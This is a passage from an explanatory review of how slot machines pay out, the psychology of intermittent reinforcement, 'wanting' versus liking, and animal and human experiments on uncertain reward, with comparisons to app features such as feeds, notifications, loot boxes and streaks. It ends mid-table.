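# Intermittent rewards and compulsive use in gambling machines and apps

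## How gambling machines pay, and what wanting and compulsion mean

Gambling machines take a stake, draw a random outcome and pay a prize on some of those outcomes. The most common kind is the slot machine, on which a player tries to line up matching symbols on three or more reels. Slot machines are found in casinos, bars and arcades, and versions of the same games run on websites and phones. Slot machine players often turn up in treatment clinics, though this alone does not show that the machines are unusually addictive. Turner and Horbay, in *How do slot machines and other electronic gambling machines actually work?*, cite Ontario figures in which electronic machines accounted for 37.7% of people in treatment. They also cite other researchers who reply that machines are just the easiest form of intense gambling to find.

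Critics of social media and video games often compare those products to slot machines. The comparison raises the empirical question of whether unpredictable rewards, losses that look like wins and play without natural breaks keep people going when they do not enjoy it. A second question is whether software that learns to maximize clicks or viewing time might arrive at the same tactics without a designer asking for them. Both questions require some arithmetic about the machines and carefully defined terms, because an activity can be rewarding in the technical sense without being enjoyable, and heavy use is not necessarily compulsive.

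### What happens when a player presses the button

A modern slot machine is a computer that runs a program called a random number generator, which produces thousands of numbers a second, whether or not anyone is playing. In the design that Turner and Horbay describe, the program multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds a second constant, divides by a third and keeps the remainder. Someone who knew the constants and the current number could predict the rest, but the player knows neither. When the player presses the button, the machine takes the number the generator has reached at that millisecond and maps it to a reel position. A slightly later press brings a different result. The reels then spin for a few seconds to display an outcome that is already set.

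Physical reels limit the prizes a machine can offer, since three reels with 22 stops each allow only 10,648 combinations. Manufacturers avoid this limit by using longer "virtual" reels held in software. Harrigan and Dixon, in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the design documents for four games in Ontario casinos. One game, Double Diamond Deluxe, had 72 stops on each virtual reel, which makes 373,248 combinations. Many virtual stops can point to one blank on the physical reel and very few to the jackpot symbol, so a player can learn little about the odds by counting the pictures on the reel.

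Spins on such a machine are independent, so a machine that has paid nothing all evening is no more likely to pay on the next press. Haw (2008), in *Random-ratio schedules of reinforcement*, points out that learning researchers would call this a random-ratio schedule, not the variable-ratio schedule of many psychology textbooks. Britain allows an exception. The Gambling Commission's *How can gaming machines meet their %RTP if they are random?* describes "compensated" machines, found for example in pubs, whose software compares recent payouts with a target and slightly adjusts the odds or the prizes. The Commission, which regulates gambling in Britain, forbids such adjustments online in its *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021).

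### The price of a spin and the cost of an hour

Return to player is the share of all money staked that a machine pays back in the long run. The house edge is the remainder, so a 94% return means a 6% edge. The Gambling Commission gives the example of a simple game with three reels of 20 positions each, which makes 8,000 possible combinations. At 50p a spin, playing every combination once would cost £4,000. The prizes add up to £3,600, so the return is 90%. Replacing one blank with a cherry on the third reel raises the return to 92%.

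Hit frequency, the share of spins that pay anything, is separate from the return. In the Commission's example, only 56 of the 8,000 combinations win, a hit frequency of 0.7%. Video slots pay far more often because players can bet on many lines across the screen at once. Harrigan and Dixon examined all 259 million outcomes of the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania and found that it paid on 5.25% of spins with one line in play and on 33.52% with 15. About three in five of the 15-line "wins" were smaller than the total bet. *The maximum rewards at the minimum price* (Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues, 2011) showed that spreading minimum bets over more lines makes a machine pay more often while the return stays the same. A designer can therefore make a game feel generous without making it cheaper to play.

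What it costs to play depends on speed as well:

Expected loss per hour = stake × (1 − return to player) × (3,600 ÷ seconds per spin)

The Gambling Commission allows online slots to run no faster than one spin every 2.5 seconds. At that pace, a player staking £1 a spin on a game with a 94% return makes 1,440 spins an hour and loses an average of 6p on each, or £86.40 an hour. At one spin every 5 seconds, the average loss halves to £43.20 an hour. The Gambling Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* made five seconds the minimum for online casino games other than slots and poker between players. Harrigan and Dixon timed the other paces in the table with a watch in an Ontario casino.

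| Seconds per spin | Spins per hour | Expected loss at £1 and 94% | Where this pace occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 | £36.00 | Ontario games with mechanical reels |
| 5 | 720 | £43.20 | British minimum for online casino games other than slots |
| 3 | 1,200 | £72.00 | Ontario video slots |
| 2.5 | 1,440 | £86.40 | British minimum for online slots |
| 1.5 | 2,400 | £144.00 | Ontario video slots when the player stops the reels early |

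Players can make 1,440 spins at £1 each without bringing £1,440, because they can stake their winnings again. The house edge applies to every stake, so a 94% return does not mean that a player who starts with £100 will leave with £94. A player who keeps going will on average lose the whole £100 after about 1,670 spins, which takes some 70 minutes at the fastest legal pace online.

These figures are averages, and the result of a single session can be very different. Volatility is the spread of results around the average. In the Commission's 50p game, the expected loss is 5p a spin, but the standard deviation is about £8.46 because one spin in a thousand, on average, wins a £250 jackpot. Over an hour of 1,440 spins, the expected loss is £72 and the standard deviation is about £320. More than a third of players would finish the hour ahead if none of them ran out of money first. The house edge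 becomes clear only over tens of thousands of spins, and the Commission says a random game typically needs a million or more to reach its stated return.

Players can hardly tell how much a machine costs to play. The Ontario regulator had approved versions of Lobstermania with returns from 85% to 96.2%. They looked identical, but the 85% version cost about four times as much per spin as the 96.2% version. Harrigan and Dixon (2010) simulated 2,000 first-time players who each brought $100 to an 85% or a 98% version of a game and played until broke. The median player's experience did not differ significantly between the two versions, though the lucky minority did much better on the 98% one.

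### Reinforcement, wanting and liking

*A history of addiction through the six editions of Kandel's Principles* quotes Koob and Nestler's definition of a reinforcer as "any event that increases the probability of a response". Reinforcement is the process by which it does so. Intermittent reinforcement means rewarding an action only some of the times that someone performs it. Zack, St. George and Clark (2020) observe in *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction* that slot play has the form of a standard learning experiment: the machine signals that reward is available, the player presses a button, and after a few seconds the reels show a win or a loss. Calling a payout reinforcing means that it makes the player more likely to press again, whether or not the player enjoys it.

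The usual terms for separating pleasure from motivation, liking and "wanting", come from the psychologists Robinson and Berridge. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they define liking as the pleasure of receiving a reward and "wanting" as the pull of a reward or its cues on behaviour. They use quotation marks because "wanting" need not be conscious. They propose that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system more reactive to drug cues, so "wanting" grows while liking stays level or falls. They developed the theory for drugs and have since extended it, more tentatively, to gambling and other behaviours.

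Experimenters can measure liking in rats by their facial reactions because rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips as usual when experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes how experimenters measure "wanting" by how fast a rat runs down an alley for food, how much effort it will spend, and how strongly it approaches a cue that predicts the reward.

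To measure liking in people, researchers mostly ask for ratings. Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings. To measure wanting, researchers either see how hard someone will work for a thing or ask how much they want it right now. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* warns that effort measures are less useful for explaining behaviour, because they mix the motive with the act. This matters for apps, because if hours of use are the evidence that people want an app, wanting cannot also explain those hours. Ratings miss whatever a person is unaware of. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge retell, cocaine users said that two buttons both delivered worthless placebo, but they still more often pressed the one that delivered a very low dose of cocaine.

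Wanting and liking can separate completely in rats. With the right brain stimulation, the animals repeatedly return to a rod that gives them painful shocks. The human evidence is milder. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more as time went on, while their liking for it stayed high. A compulsive user may therefore still enjoy the activity, and reports of some pleasure from gamblers or scrollers do not refute the theory. Not everyone accepts so sharp a division. Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that a single specification of a goal produces both the work to obtain it and the emotion on receiving it, which would make lasting separations unusual.

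### Compulsion, habit and diagnosis

Heavy use refers only to how much someone does something, whatever the reason. An enthusiast spends long hours on something, enjoys it and is glad to do it on reflection. A habit, in the older and clearer sense, is an action that a familiar situation triggers while a person's attention is elsewhere. Robinson and Berridge repeat a story about a man who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and didn't notice that he was smoking until the visitor pointed it out. Many modern experimenters instead call an action habitual if it persists after its reward has lost its value. Robinson and Berridge reasonably object that an intense urge could produce the same persistence.

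Compulsion here means continuing to pursue something despite harm, while sincerely wanting to stop or cut down and repeatedly failing to. A person can be compulsive without being helpless. On Robinson and Berridge's account, a compulsive urge works through choice. People can resist it at one moment and give in at another, and they still respond to incentives and threats. Habit alone explains compulsion poorly, because a drug user who must find money and a dealer every day has to solve new problems, which automatic routines do not do.

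Gambling disorder is the clinical version. Under the DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a clinician looks for gambling that causes significant distress or impairment and for at least four of nine signs within 12 months:

- needing to bet more money for the same excitement
- restlessness or irritability when cutting down
- repeated failed attempts to control, reduce or stop gambling
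- preoccupation with gambling
- gambling when distressed
- going back to win money lost
- lying about the extent of it
- risking or losing a relationship, job or opportunity
- relying on others for money

The clinician must also rule out a manic episode as a better explanation for the gambling. None of the signs depends on a set number of hours or pounds, or on whether the gambler still enjoys gambling. "Problem gambling", the term most surveys use, is broader. It covers gambling that harms the gambler or others, and researchers usually identify it with a screening questionnaire, without a clinician.

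Problematic social media use has no equivalent diagnosis. Gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction that the DSM-5-TR recognizes as a diagnosis, as *Is Social Media Misuse A Bad Habit or Harmful Addiction?* explains, though the manual lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's classification does include gaming disorder. Kuntz (2026), in *Engineered Addiction*, notes that problematic social media use might fit its residual category of "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviors", but that the evidence has gaps and estimates of prevalence vary widely. Juries have found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to young users, but the verdicts don't settle whether problematic use is a disorder. Researchers can score people on the Social Media Disorder Scale and the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, both listed in a resource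 document from the American Psychiatric Association (2026), but there is no agreed disorder for the scales to detect.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 US adults and concluded that Instagram users may overestimate how addicted they are, and that habit drives most excessive use, according to the press release in Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. They suspect that news coverage encourages the mistake, according to Nature Asia (2025). Their result is a good reason to distrust users' own reports of addiction. It is weaker evidence that habit drives most excessive use, because habit and wanting can each lead someone to open an app thirty times a day.

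### The app features and the claims about them

Four features of apps and games come up most often in comparisons with slot machines. A feed is a scrolling, often endless list of posts or videos, in which each swipe may or may not bring something good. Notifications are alerts that call a user back at irregular times; unlike a payout, they can arrive when the user has done nothing. Loot boxes, video-game items whose contents depend on chance, most resemble slot machines, especially when players pay for them. Streaks, which count consecutive days of use and reset after a missed day, hardly resemble them, because the reward is entirely predictable and the pressure comes from the prospect of losing the count. Zack and colleagues suggest that games can combine uncertainty about whether a reward comes, when it comes, and how large it is, and that an unlimited supply of new versions could keep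 rewards surprising. They also point out that most of daily life is uncertain without being addictive, so unpredictability alone cannot explain addiction.

The comparison contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. One is that these features increase persistence, meaning that people continue longer or return more often than they would without them. Experiments can test this directly.

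Another claim is that the features do so without adding enjoyment. Showing this requires separate measures of use and of liking, ideally from the same people with and without the feature. Long hours of use are not enough evidence, and neither is regret, because people also regret things they enjoyed at the time.

Engagement optimizers are systems that choose what to show or do in order to maximize measured use. The last claim is that they find these tactics on their own, given only a target such as clicks or return visits. A streak that a product manager designed is not evidence for this claim, however well it works. The claim is plausible because clicks and visits measure what people pursue, and a system that learns only from them has no direct measure of whether people liked what they got.

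## Experiments on intermittent reward in animals and people

The idea that unpredictable payouts keep gamblers playing owes much to B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who studied how rewards affect behaviour in pigeons and rats. Knapp (1997), in *Behaviorism and Public Policy*, quotes Skinner's claim that if customers will not give a casino their money for nothing, the casino can get the same result by returning some of it on a variable-ratio schedule. Skinner became interested in intermittent rewards one Saturday afternoon when the laboratory was running out of food pellets and he wondered why a rat had to get one for every press of the lever.

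### What the pigeons did

That story appears in a foreword to Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). The book reports about 70,000 hours of recordings, mostly of hungry pigeons pecking at a disc on the wall of a box. Some pecks brought a tray of grain within reach for a few seconds. Each peck moved a pen up one step on a moving roll of paper, so a steeper line meant faster pecking.

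The basic schedules differ in whether pecks or minutes count towards the next reward, and in whether the number required is fixed or varies. When every 210th peck brought food (a fixed ratio), pigeons pecked fast and paused after eating. When food became available ten minutes after the last reward (a fixed interval), they stopped after eating and sped up as the ten minutes ran out. Varying the interval produced steady pecking. Varying the number of pecks (a variable ratio) usually produced fast pecking without a regular pause.

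Individual birds differed a lot. Ferster and Skinner trained two pigeons on a variable ratio that averaged 360 pecks, using a shuffled list of requirements from 1 to 720. One bird kept up about seven pecks a second for long stretches of one session, then stopped for more than an hour in the next. The other never sustained a high rate. Both had worked up to 360 in stages, because a pigeon that goes straight from food for every peck to a large ratio stops pecking. People may have a similar limit. Armour and Bizo (2014), in *Modeling Gambling*, found that adults using a simulated gaming machine played faster as wins became rarer, up to a point, and then slowed down.

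On a ratio schedule, a faster bird eats sooner, so fast pecking might result from frequent food rather than from the schedule itself. Ferster and Skinner tested this by wiring two boxes together. Whenever a pigeon on a variable ratio earned food, its partner in another room could also get food with its next peck. The two birds ate equally often, but the partner gained almost nothing by pecking faster. By the fourth session, the first bird was pecking two or three times a second and the partner less than once a second. A second pair gave a much weaker result. The bird on the variable ratio slowed almost to a stop, and after a fresh start it pecked at about the same overall rate as its partner. Later experiments with more pairs confirmed that birds on the variable ratio pecked faster than their partners.

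*The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), Skinner's article for American Scientist, describes a pigeon that pecked 73,000 times in four and a half hours after the food stopped. It had been trained on a fixed ratio of 900 pecks, so its rewards had been rare but predictable. Birds trained on variable ratios mostly gave up after 3,000 to 8,000 pecks, which Ferster and Skinner called "fairly rapid extinction". A bird trained on a variable interval made 18,000 pecks at a slowly falling rate. The birds had different histories, so we can't rank the schedules by these totals, but the totals don't suggest that pecking trained on variable ratios is unusually hard to extinguish.

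### Variable ratios and random ratios

Slot machines use a random ratio schedule, although Skinner called the variable ratio "the heart of all gambling devices" and Macmillan's *Variable ratio schedules of reinforcement* still describes the schedule on a slot machine as identical to the one in a pigeon's box. A variable ratio takes the number of presses needed for each win from a preset list. Haw gives the example of a list containing 1, 2, 3 and 4, which averages 2.5 presses per win. The first press has a 0.25 chance of paying. If it fails, three of the four numbers remain possible, so the chance rises to 0.33 on the second press and, if that fails, to 0.50 on the third. The fourth press is certain to pay.

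On a random ratio with the same average, every press has a 0.4 chance of being rewarded, regardless of earlier presses. About 13% of rewards take more than four presses, and there is no upper limit on the wait. With Ferster and Skinner's list, pigeons never had to peck more than 720 times for food, but on a random ratio with the same average, about one reward in seven would have taken more than 720 pecks.

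On a variable ratio, it makes sense to raise the stake after several losses, because a win is getting closer. On a slot machine, the same reasoning is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. Random ratios also produce more wins in quick succession. Haw placed 856 bets on a real machine that paid once every 2.56 presses on average. More than 35% of first presses after a win paid again, compared with 25% on the variable-ratio list. Haw suspects that players notice these quick wins and long runs of losses more easily than the average number of presses per win.

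There is little evidence that the difference affects how people play. Haw knew of only one published comparison in people, by Hurlburt, Knapp and Knowles in 1980. They had 20 students bet pretend money on simulated machines of both kinds, and found no difference in the students' preferences or stakes. Haw objects that the simulation was unrealistic, the trials were few, and the statistical test could detect only very large effects. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) cites an animal experiment that also found no difference between fixed, variable and random ratios. It also cites newer work that found more persistence on random than on fixed ratios when rewards were very sparse. The textbooks describe the machines incorrectly, but it is unclear whether this leads to wrong predictions about how people play.

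### Why partly rewarded behaviour lasts longer

Behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time usually lasts longer after rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this seemingly paradoxical result the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

One explanation is that it is hard to notice when intermittent rewards stop. A player whose machine has always paid can tell after a single loss that something has changed, while a player used to frequent losses cannot. If *p* is the chance of a win on each spin, the chance of *n* losses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a player decides that the machine has stopped paying once the chance of such a long losing run on a working machine is below 5%. If *p* is 0.1, the player needs 29 losses in a row to decide this, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%.

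| Win rate | Losing run needed | Wins expected in that many spins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

*Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) reviews several rival explanations. In one of them, the deciding factor is the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. After ten losses, a player used to winning one spin in ten has missed one win, but a player used to winning every time has missed ten. Experiments struggle to tell this explanation from the detection account because, except at very high win rates, the run of losses that would arouse suspicion always contains between two and three missing wins (last column of the table).

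The psychologist Abram Amsel's explanation relies on frustration. An animal that earns only occasional rewards is often frustrated, but sometimes gets a reward when it carries on, so it learns to keep going when frustrated. An animal that is rewarded every time doesn't learn this. *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on fear and frustration in birds, describes a similar explanation that doesn't involve emotion. When trials follow each other closely, the animal still remembers the last outcome as it responds again. Partly rewarded animals have learned to respond with a recent failure in memory, so extinction feels more familiar to them. Spins on a slot machine are seconds apart, which is close enough for this to happen.

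In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev propose that people choose whichever option gave the best rewards in similar past situations, meaning those that followed the same sequence of four outcomes. If so, someone who has often seen a win follow four losses would have a reason to try again after four more. In their experiments, intermittent reward made people somewhat more likely to keep choosing the option it was meant to promote after rewards stopped, but it reduced their choice of that option by much more while rewards were still coming.

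None of these explanations fits all the data. Most experiments compare one group on partial reward with another on constant reward. When the same individual experiences both, the results conflict. Lowe and colleagues compare an experiment in which rats showed the usual effect with one in which people persisted longer at the task that had always brought a reward. Frustration theory does not explain why the usual effect should appear within a single animal. Lowe and colleagues' computer model reproduces both results, which suggests that the outcome depends on whether the expectation of no reward can guide a choice between several responses or is tied to just one. The conflicting results make it hard to apply the effect to gamblers or app users, who deal with many reliable and unreliable rewards every day.

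### Tests with gamblers and simulated machines

If the effect helps to keep people gambling, frequent gamblers might show more of it. Horsley, Osborne and colleagues (2012), in *High-frequency gamblers show increased resistance to extinction following partial reinforcement*, tested 19 frequent and 21 infrequent gamblers on a computer task. After partial reward, the frequent gamblers made the target response more times once rewards had stopped, and the difference between partial and constant reward was larger for them. The experiment cannot show whether years of gambling caused this or whether people who persist more easily are more likely to become frequent gamblers.

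James and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly assigning 122 people from the University of Nottingham community to simulated slot machines that paid out on either 70% or 30% of spins, with a gap of either 3 or 10 seconds between spins. On each spin the participant could gamble 3p or skip. Once a participant had won £10, the machine secretly stopped paying out for 50 spins.

The paper's regression models imply that a typical participant gambled on roughly 19 to 32 of the 50 unwinnable spins after playing a machine with a 30% win rate, but only 6 to 10 after one with a 70% win rate. The detection calculation gives 9 and 3 spins, which is roughly the right proportion, but people kept going two or three times longer than that. More impulsive participants also persisted longer. While the machines were still paying out, however, people gambled more often on the 70% machine.

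The evidence on timing is weaker. Among people who had used the 30% machine, those with the 10-second gap persisted longer than those with the 3-second gap, which is surprising given that real machines have become faster. The effect was fairly small, and James and colleagues had excluded three people from the group with the low win rate and long gap because they quit almost as soon as they reached £10. Excluding them raised that group's average persistence, which might account for the effect of the gap. The effect of the win rate is far too large to depend on three people.

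Extinction is also an awkward way to measure persistence in humans. Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, found that people tended to keep pressing a button through repeated sessions without reward, whichever schedule they had been on. Most persisted more after partial reward, but the study had only five participants. They also pressed more on buttons that had never given a reward, so some of the pressing may have been exploration or boredom. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* mentions that participants may stop for reasons unrelated to reward, such as needing the toilet or having something better to do.

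### Real machines keep paying

These experiments are difficult to apply to gambling mainly because a real slot machine never enters extinction. The odds stay the same during a losing run, so the gambler has no change to detect. At 600 spins an hour and a win rate of 0.1, a machine that is working normally produces a losing run of 29 or more nearly three times an hour. The partial reinforcement extinction effect may help explain why a player sits through such a run, but it does not explain why someone goes on playing for months on a machine that keeps paying out less than it takes in.

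The laboratory stakes also differ from those on a real machine, where the player loses on average from the first spin. In James and colleagues' game, the average win was 20p and a spin cost 3p, so even the 30% machine made the player an average profit of at least 3p a spin. Gambling was the sensible choice until the payouts stopped, and the 50 unwinnable spins could cost at most £1.50 of the £10 already won. Skinner claimed in the American Scientist article that animals will use more energy working for food than the food supplies, which is closer to the gambler's position. But a pigeon kept below its normal weight has few alternatives and needs food badly.

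In some experiments, payouts continue throughout. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* describes one in which Ferrari and colleagues had 60 students with no experience of slot machines play 200 spins on a realistic simulation on each of three visits. As they gained practice, the students played faster and changed their bets less often, though they also paused longer after large wins. The experiment shows that play becomes more routine, but it had no comparison group with predictable rewards, so it cannot establish that unpredictability was the cause.

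Intermittent reward is also too common to explain compulsion on its own. Ferster and Skinner wrote that most rewards outside the laboratory are intermittent, and *Studying Gambling Behaviors and Responsible Gambling Tools in a Simulated Online Casino* points out that even most gambling does no serious harm. Slot machines must add something, perhaps their speed, the effect of uncertainty on the brain's dopamine system, or near-misses that act as learned rewards, as a light or buzzer paired with food did for the pigeons. Pecks and button presses also don't show whether the animal or person enjoys the task. James and colleagues recorded choices, impulsivity, depression and beliefs about control, but did not ask whether the people who kept playing liked the game.

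## Brain and animal experiments on uncertain reward

Incentive salience theory describes one way gambling machines could increase pursuit without increasing pleasure. To apply the theory to gambling, researchers have to show that uncertain rewards stimulate the brain's dopamine system, that this makes the cues for reward more attractive, that the change lasts, and that liking does not also increase. They have tested the early steps far more often than the last one.

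### How pursuit can grow without pleasure

Incentive salience is Robinson and Berridge's technical term for "wanting". Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send signals to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. In their account, this pathway makes cues for a reward attractive and hard to ignore. The pleasure of receiving the reward depends on other processes, so a change in the dopamine pathway can change how strongly a cue attracts without changing the pleasure.

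As a simplification, a cue's pull can be treated as its learned value multiplied by the responsiveness of the dopamine system. If responsiveness doubles, the pull doubles, even though the person has learned nothing new about the reward and enjoys it no more. Hunger makes the system more responsive to food cues until the next meal. Repeated doses of drugs such as amphetamine can make it more responsive for a long time, an effect called sensitization.

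Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, describe rats that learned to associate a lever with a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. When experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats were immediately drawn to the lever, without any new learning. A rat short of salt probably enjoys salty water too, so this doesn't show "wanting" without liking. The rats that kept returning to a painful rod are a better example, but experimenters produced that behaviour by stimulating the brain directly, whereas a slot machine can affect a player only through its payouts, lights and sounds.

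### Why uncertain rewards stay surprising

Another account of dopamine concerns learning. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when a monkey gets juice it did not expect. Once a cue reliably predicts the juice, they fire at the cue and no longer at the juice, and if the juice fails to arrive, their firing dips. These bursts and dips resemble a quantity called the reward prediction error:

Error = reward received − reward expected

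New expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error

For example, a player might at first expect nothing from a machine whose prize is worth 1, and learn at a rate of 0.2. If the machine always pays, the first prediction error is 1 and the expectation rises to 0.2. The next two errors are 0.8 and 0.64, and by the tenth spin the error is 0.13. If the machine pays at random, the expectation fluctuates around the average payout and the errors never die out.

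| Chance of a prize | Expectation settles near | Error after a win | Error after a loss | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.90 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | no losses | 0 |

In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish used this model to explain drug addiction. Drugs raise dopamine chemically, so they produce a positive error even when the user fully expects them. If that error is always at least 0.3, the drug's value rises by at least 0.06 with every dose, without limit. In a 2020 review, Zack and colleagues suggest that gambling could have a similar effect because a random win is always a surprise.

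The arithmetic supports this only if losses count for less than wins. At even odds, the errors after wins and losses otherwise cancel out, so the player stays surprised but the value of the game does not rise. If each loss moved the expectation half as far as the formula says, the expectation would settle at about 0.67 instead of 0.50. The player would overrate the game, but the overestimate would not keep growing. Heck and colleagues discuss a newer model in which large or volatile errors produce this kind of lopsided learning, though the model does not establish that gambling has this effect on people.

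### Recordings from monkeys, and what they mean

In 2003, Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz published the experiment that Zack and colleagues treat as the starting point for this work. They showed two monkeys pictures that signalled a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of syrup two seconds later, and recorded 188 dopamine neurons. The neurons' bursts of firing behaved like prediction errors. When syrup came, the burst was bigger if the syrup had been less likely.

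The recordings also showed that, after some pictures, firing rose slowly until the syrup was due. The rise was largest when the chance of syrup was 50%, smaller at 25% and 75%, and absent at 0% and 100%. It was also larger when the possible amounts of syrup differed more. Fiorillo and his colleagues suggested that this extra dopamine could make gambling rewarding even though losses outnumber gains.

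When the chance of syrup was 50%, only 29% of the neurons showed a significant slow rise, compared with 9% when the syrup was certain. The monkeys licked more in anticipation as the syrup became more likely, with no peak at even odds, so their behaviour did not follow the slow signal. The experiment therefore linked uncertainty to a brain signal, but did not show that uncertainty made the monkeys keener.

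The slow rise may not represent uncertainty and could instead result from averaging many trials. Dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so their firing can increase much more after a good surprise than it can decrease after a bad one. If these signals occur at slightly different moments during the wait, an average over wins and losses may slope upwards even though no single trial does.

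The rise in dopamine may instead track how close the reward is. Zack and colleagues describe an experiment by Howe and colleagues in which rats took 5 to 10 seconds to reach food in a maze. Dopamine climbed as the rats approached the food, and the climb did not change as they learned the task, which is hard to explain if uncertainty caused it. Hart and colleagues later used the same procedure and found a slow component that grew with the variability of the reward. Nearness and uncertainty could both contribute to the rise.

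Human results are mixed too. Zald and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers who won either on every fourth trial or unpredictably on one trial in four. Dopamine release rose significantly above baseline only when wins were unpredictable. The scans can't distinguish brief bursts from a slow rise, and a significant result in one condition alone doesn't prove the conditions differ. In another experiment, researchers told Parkinson's patients that they had a 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of receiving their medication, then gave them a placebo. Only the 75% group reliably released dopamine.

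### Rats and unreliable levers

Most evidence that uncertainty increases pursuit comes from a procedure called autoshaping. A lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and then food drops into a dish whether or not the rat touched the lever. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff, nibble and bite it, while others, called goal-trackers, wait at the dish. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience to Reward Cues* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) pooled data on 1,878 rats and found that individuals varied considerably in this behavior.

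Prediction error alone does not easily explain sign-tracking. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but Heck and colleagues report that the dopamine burst moves from the food to the lever only in sign-trackers. Blocking dopamine disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but not goal-tracking. Some theorists combine the two accounts by proposing that dopamine error signals train only one of the brain's learning systems, and that sign-trackers rely more on that system.

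Patrick Anselme, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge made the lever an unreliable signal by varying whether sucrose pellets came, how many came, or both. Rats approached the lever most when both were uncertain. Rats that began with a reliable lever also became more attracted to it after the switch to uncertainty. Robinson, Anselme and colleagues later reported in *Initial uncertainty in Pavlovian reward prediction persistently elevates incentive salience* that when the lever was unreliable at first, the extra attraction persisted even after it became reliable. Because the experimenters assigned the rats to conditions at random, Zack and colleagues conclude that uncertainty caused the change.

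This result is well established in rats, but incentive salience theory doesn't predict it. Under the theory, a lever that brings food half the time should acquire less value than one that always does. Heck and colleagues also point out that animals offered a choice almost never prefer uncertain rewards. Fiorillo and his colleagues had cited evidence that animals prefer variable schedules, so the answer depends on how the experimenters arrange the choice.

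Heck and colleagues favour one of several rival explanations, in which an unreliable cue presents a challenge and the body responds with stress hormones and effort, which indirectly raise dopamine. They also consider exploration, in which an animal searches harder for a better signal when one fails, as a dog does when its owner only pretends to throw a ball. A third explanation is frustration, which Amsel used to explain behaviour that is rewarded only some of the time.

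*Amphetamine-induced sensitization and reward uncertainty similarly enhance incentive salience for conditioned cues* (2015) bears on the stress explanation. Rats received repeated amphetamine, repeated restraint in a confined space, or neither, and then trained with a reliable or an unreliable lever. Amphetamine made rats with a reliable lever as attracted to it as other rats were to an unreliable one. Combining amphetamine with an unreliable lever did not increase the attraction further. The drug and uncertainty may work through the same mechanism, or the rats may already have been sign-tracking nearly as much as they could. Restraint did not make the lever more attractive, which counts against stress as a sufficient explanation.

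Results are less consistent in pigeons than in rats. Heck and colleagues cite an experiment in which pigeons pecked far more at an uncertain cue. But in *Decreased Key Pecking in Response to Reward Uncertainty and Surprising Delay Extension in Pigeons* (Wittek, Wittek and colleagues, 2021), eight pigeons with a 25% chance of food pecked less than eight with certain food. The difference was clear in sessions 2 to 8 of 12. The uncertain group had received a quarter as much food over the same number of trials, so it may have learned more slowly. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, note that learning often depends on the number of rewards per unit of time and not on their probability per trial. Experiments that change the probability often change the rate as well.

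### Does exposure leave a lasting change?

Amphetamine releases dopamine and makes rats run about. A rat whose dopamine system has become more reactive should run more on the same dose. Researchers can therefore use amphetamine to test whether a history of uncertain rewards affects rats in a similar way to a history of drug use.

Singer and colleagues gave rats 55 daily one-hour sessions of pressing a lever for saccharin. A fixed group needed exactly 20 presses for each reward, and a variable group needed 20 on average. The variable group moved about 50% more than the fixed group after a low dose of amphetamine, but the groups did not differ after an injection of salt water. Mascia and colleagues later used the same training and found that rats in the variable group released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens after amphetamine and took more of the drug when they could give it to themselves.

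Zack, Featherstone and colleagues (2014), in *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli*, tested whether uncertainty would have this effect without any lever to press. In 15 daily sessions, rats saw a light that was followed by access to sucrose with a probability that depended on their group. The researchers ran three experiments on a total of 112 rats, eight per group, and expected the rats with a 50% chance of sucrose to react most to amphetamine.

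| Experiment | Groups (chance of sucrose after the light) | Result on amphetamine |
|---|---|---|
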